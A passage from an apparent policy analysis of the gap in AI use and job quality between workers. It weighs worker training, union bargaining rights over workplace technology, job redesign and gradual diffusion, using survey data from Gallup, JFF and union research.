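JFF recommends that employers train all their workers in AI and that public agencies make access more consistent. The best evidence for these recommendations comes from experiments in which less educated or less skilled people gained the most when everyone had the same tool. If workers in lower-quality jobs use AI less only because they lack tools or training, providing them is also the cheapest remedy.

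Training is of limited use in many of these jobs because a chatbot can do little of the work. A care assistant could learn to write shift notes with AI and save ten minutes a day, but she would still spend most of the day washing and feeding people. Training also doesn't determine whether she can spend the saved time with her patients or is given another patient to look after.

#### Give workers bargaining or consultation rights

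Supporters of stronger rights want workers to have some control over that decision. Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 American union members in early 2025 and found that 38% knew of at least one provision in their contract on electronic monitoring or automated management. The most common kind requires the employer to tell workers about such tools. Black, Hispanic, younger and less educated members were more likely to report these provisions.

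Members with more of the six possible provisions also felt that they had more say. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's appendix to his report, each additional provision was associated with a 0.31-point increase on a five-point scale of agreement that "I have meaningful input into how technology is used at my job." The increase was 0.21 points after adjusting for the member's background, industry and union. Contracts may give workers more say, but active members are also more likely both to know their contract and to feel that they have influence.

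Even so, most union members said they lack such input, and nearly half didn't know whether their contract covers these tools. The provisions also aren't concentrated in the industries where workers report the most automated management.

Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan found that union members have larger voice gaps over technology than other workers, partly because they want more influence. A union contract could therefore lower workers' AJQS score even while increasing their influence. Suppose a clerk has no influence and wants a little. Her union then wins a right to advance notice. She now has a little influence but wants a lot. On the scale of none, a little, some and a lot, her gap has grown from one step to two.

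The main objection is that few workers could use these rights. American Compass, a conservative think tank, agrees that workers need a say in how employers introduce AI, but argues that traditional unions can't help much because they are "nearly extinct in the private sector". It adds that the effects of new technology are hard to predict and therefore hard to bargain over. TechEquity's *Take the mic worker voice* (2025) describes unions as the most effective way for workers to influence technology, but acknowledges that only a minority of workers belong to one and also looks for other mechanisms.

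Employers can also use the same technology against organising. *Who's Got the Power?*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes how companies use monitoring and worker data to identify and obstruct people trying to form a union. Steffens, a former officer of the Communications Workers of America, made a similar argument in testimony to a US House committee. Both are advocates, but Hertel-Fernandez cites surveys of union organisers that support their claims. The share of private-sector union elections in which employers used electronic surveillance against organising rose from 14% in 1999–2003 to 32% in 2016–2021.

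#### Redesign low-quality jobs directly

Employers could also improve jobs whether or not the people doing them use AI. Research that Gallup cites, including a study of the clothing chain Gap, found that better scheduling reduces staff turnover, and that in shops it can raise sales while lowering labour costs. In the AJQS, employees with predictable, stable schedules and some control over their hours rated their job satisfaction at 7.05 out of 10, compared with 6.00 for those with low-quality schedules.

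This would address the AJQS gap more directly than any course on chatbots, because it changes the job conditions that the score measures. The difficulty is the number of jobs that would have to improve. For people who never use AI to hold quality jobs at the same rate as weekly users (52%), employers would have to move about 11 of every 100 employees into quality jobs (20% of the 54 who never use AI). The national share of employees in quality jobs rose by one point in a year.

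Better schedules alone wouldn't be enough for many of them either, because scheduling is only part of one of the five dimensions of job quality. Many of these jobs would also need higher pay, which costs employers more than publishing shifts two weeks ahead. Some employers might respond by hiring fewer people.

#### Let diffusion close the gap

Others might prefer to wait, since cheap and useful tools tend to spread without much help. Gallup's figures give this view some support. Between 2023 and the second quarter of 2026, frequent AI use rose from 17% to 51% among leaders and from 15% to 36% among managers. Among employees who manage nobody, it rose from 9% to 26%, which is above the leaders' 2023 rate.

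The gap in frequent AI use between leaders and these employees grew from 8 percentage points in 2023 to 25 in 2026. The ratio hardly changed, with leaders 1.9 times as likely to use AI frequently in 2023 and 2.0 times as likely in 2026. The percentage-point gap should eventually shrink, because leaders' use can't rise above 100%, but that could take years if it happens at all.

A lack of interest may also limit how far AI spreads on its own. The share of JFF's respondents who want to use AI more fell from 48% in 2024 to 37% in 2025, and was lower among women (31%) than men (44%). Some of the decline may come from people who already use it as much as they want.

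AI may also reach workers in different forms. A hospital administrator might get an AI assistant that drafts her letters, while a porter at the same hospital gets software that sends him to the next ward and records how long he takes. Both would work with AI, but the porter might have less control over his day than before.
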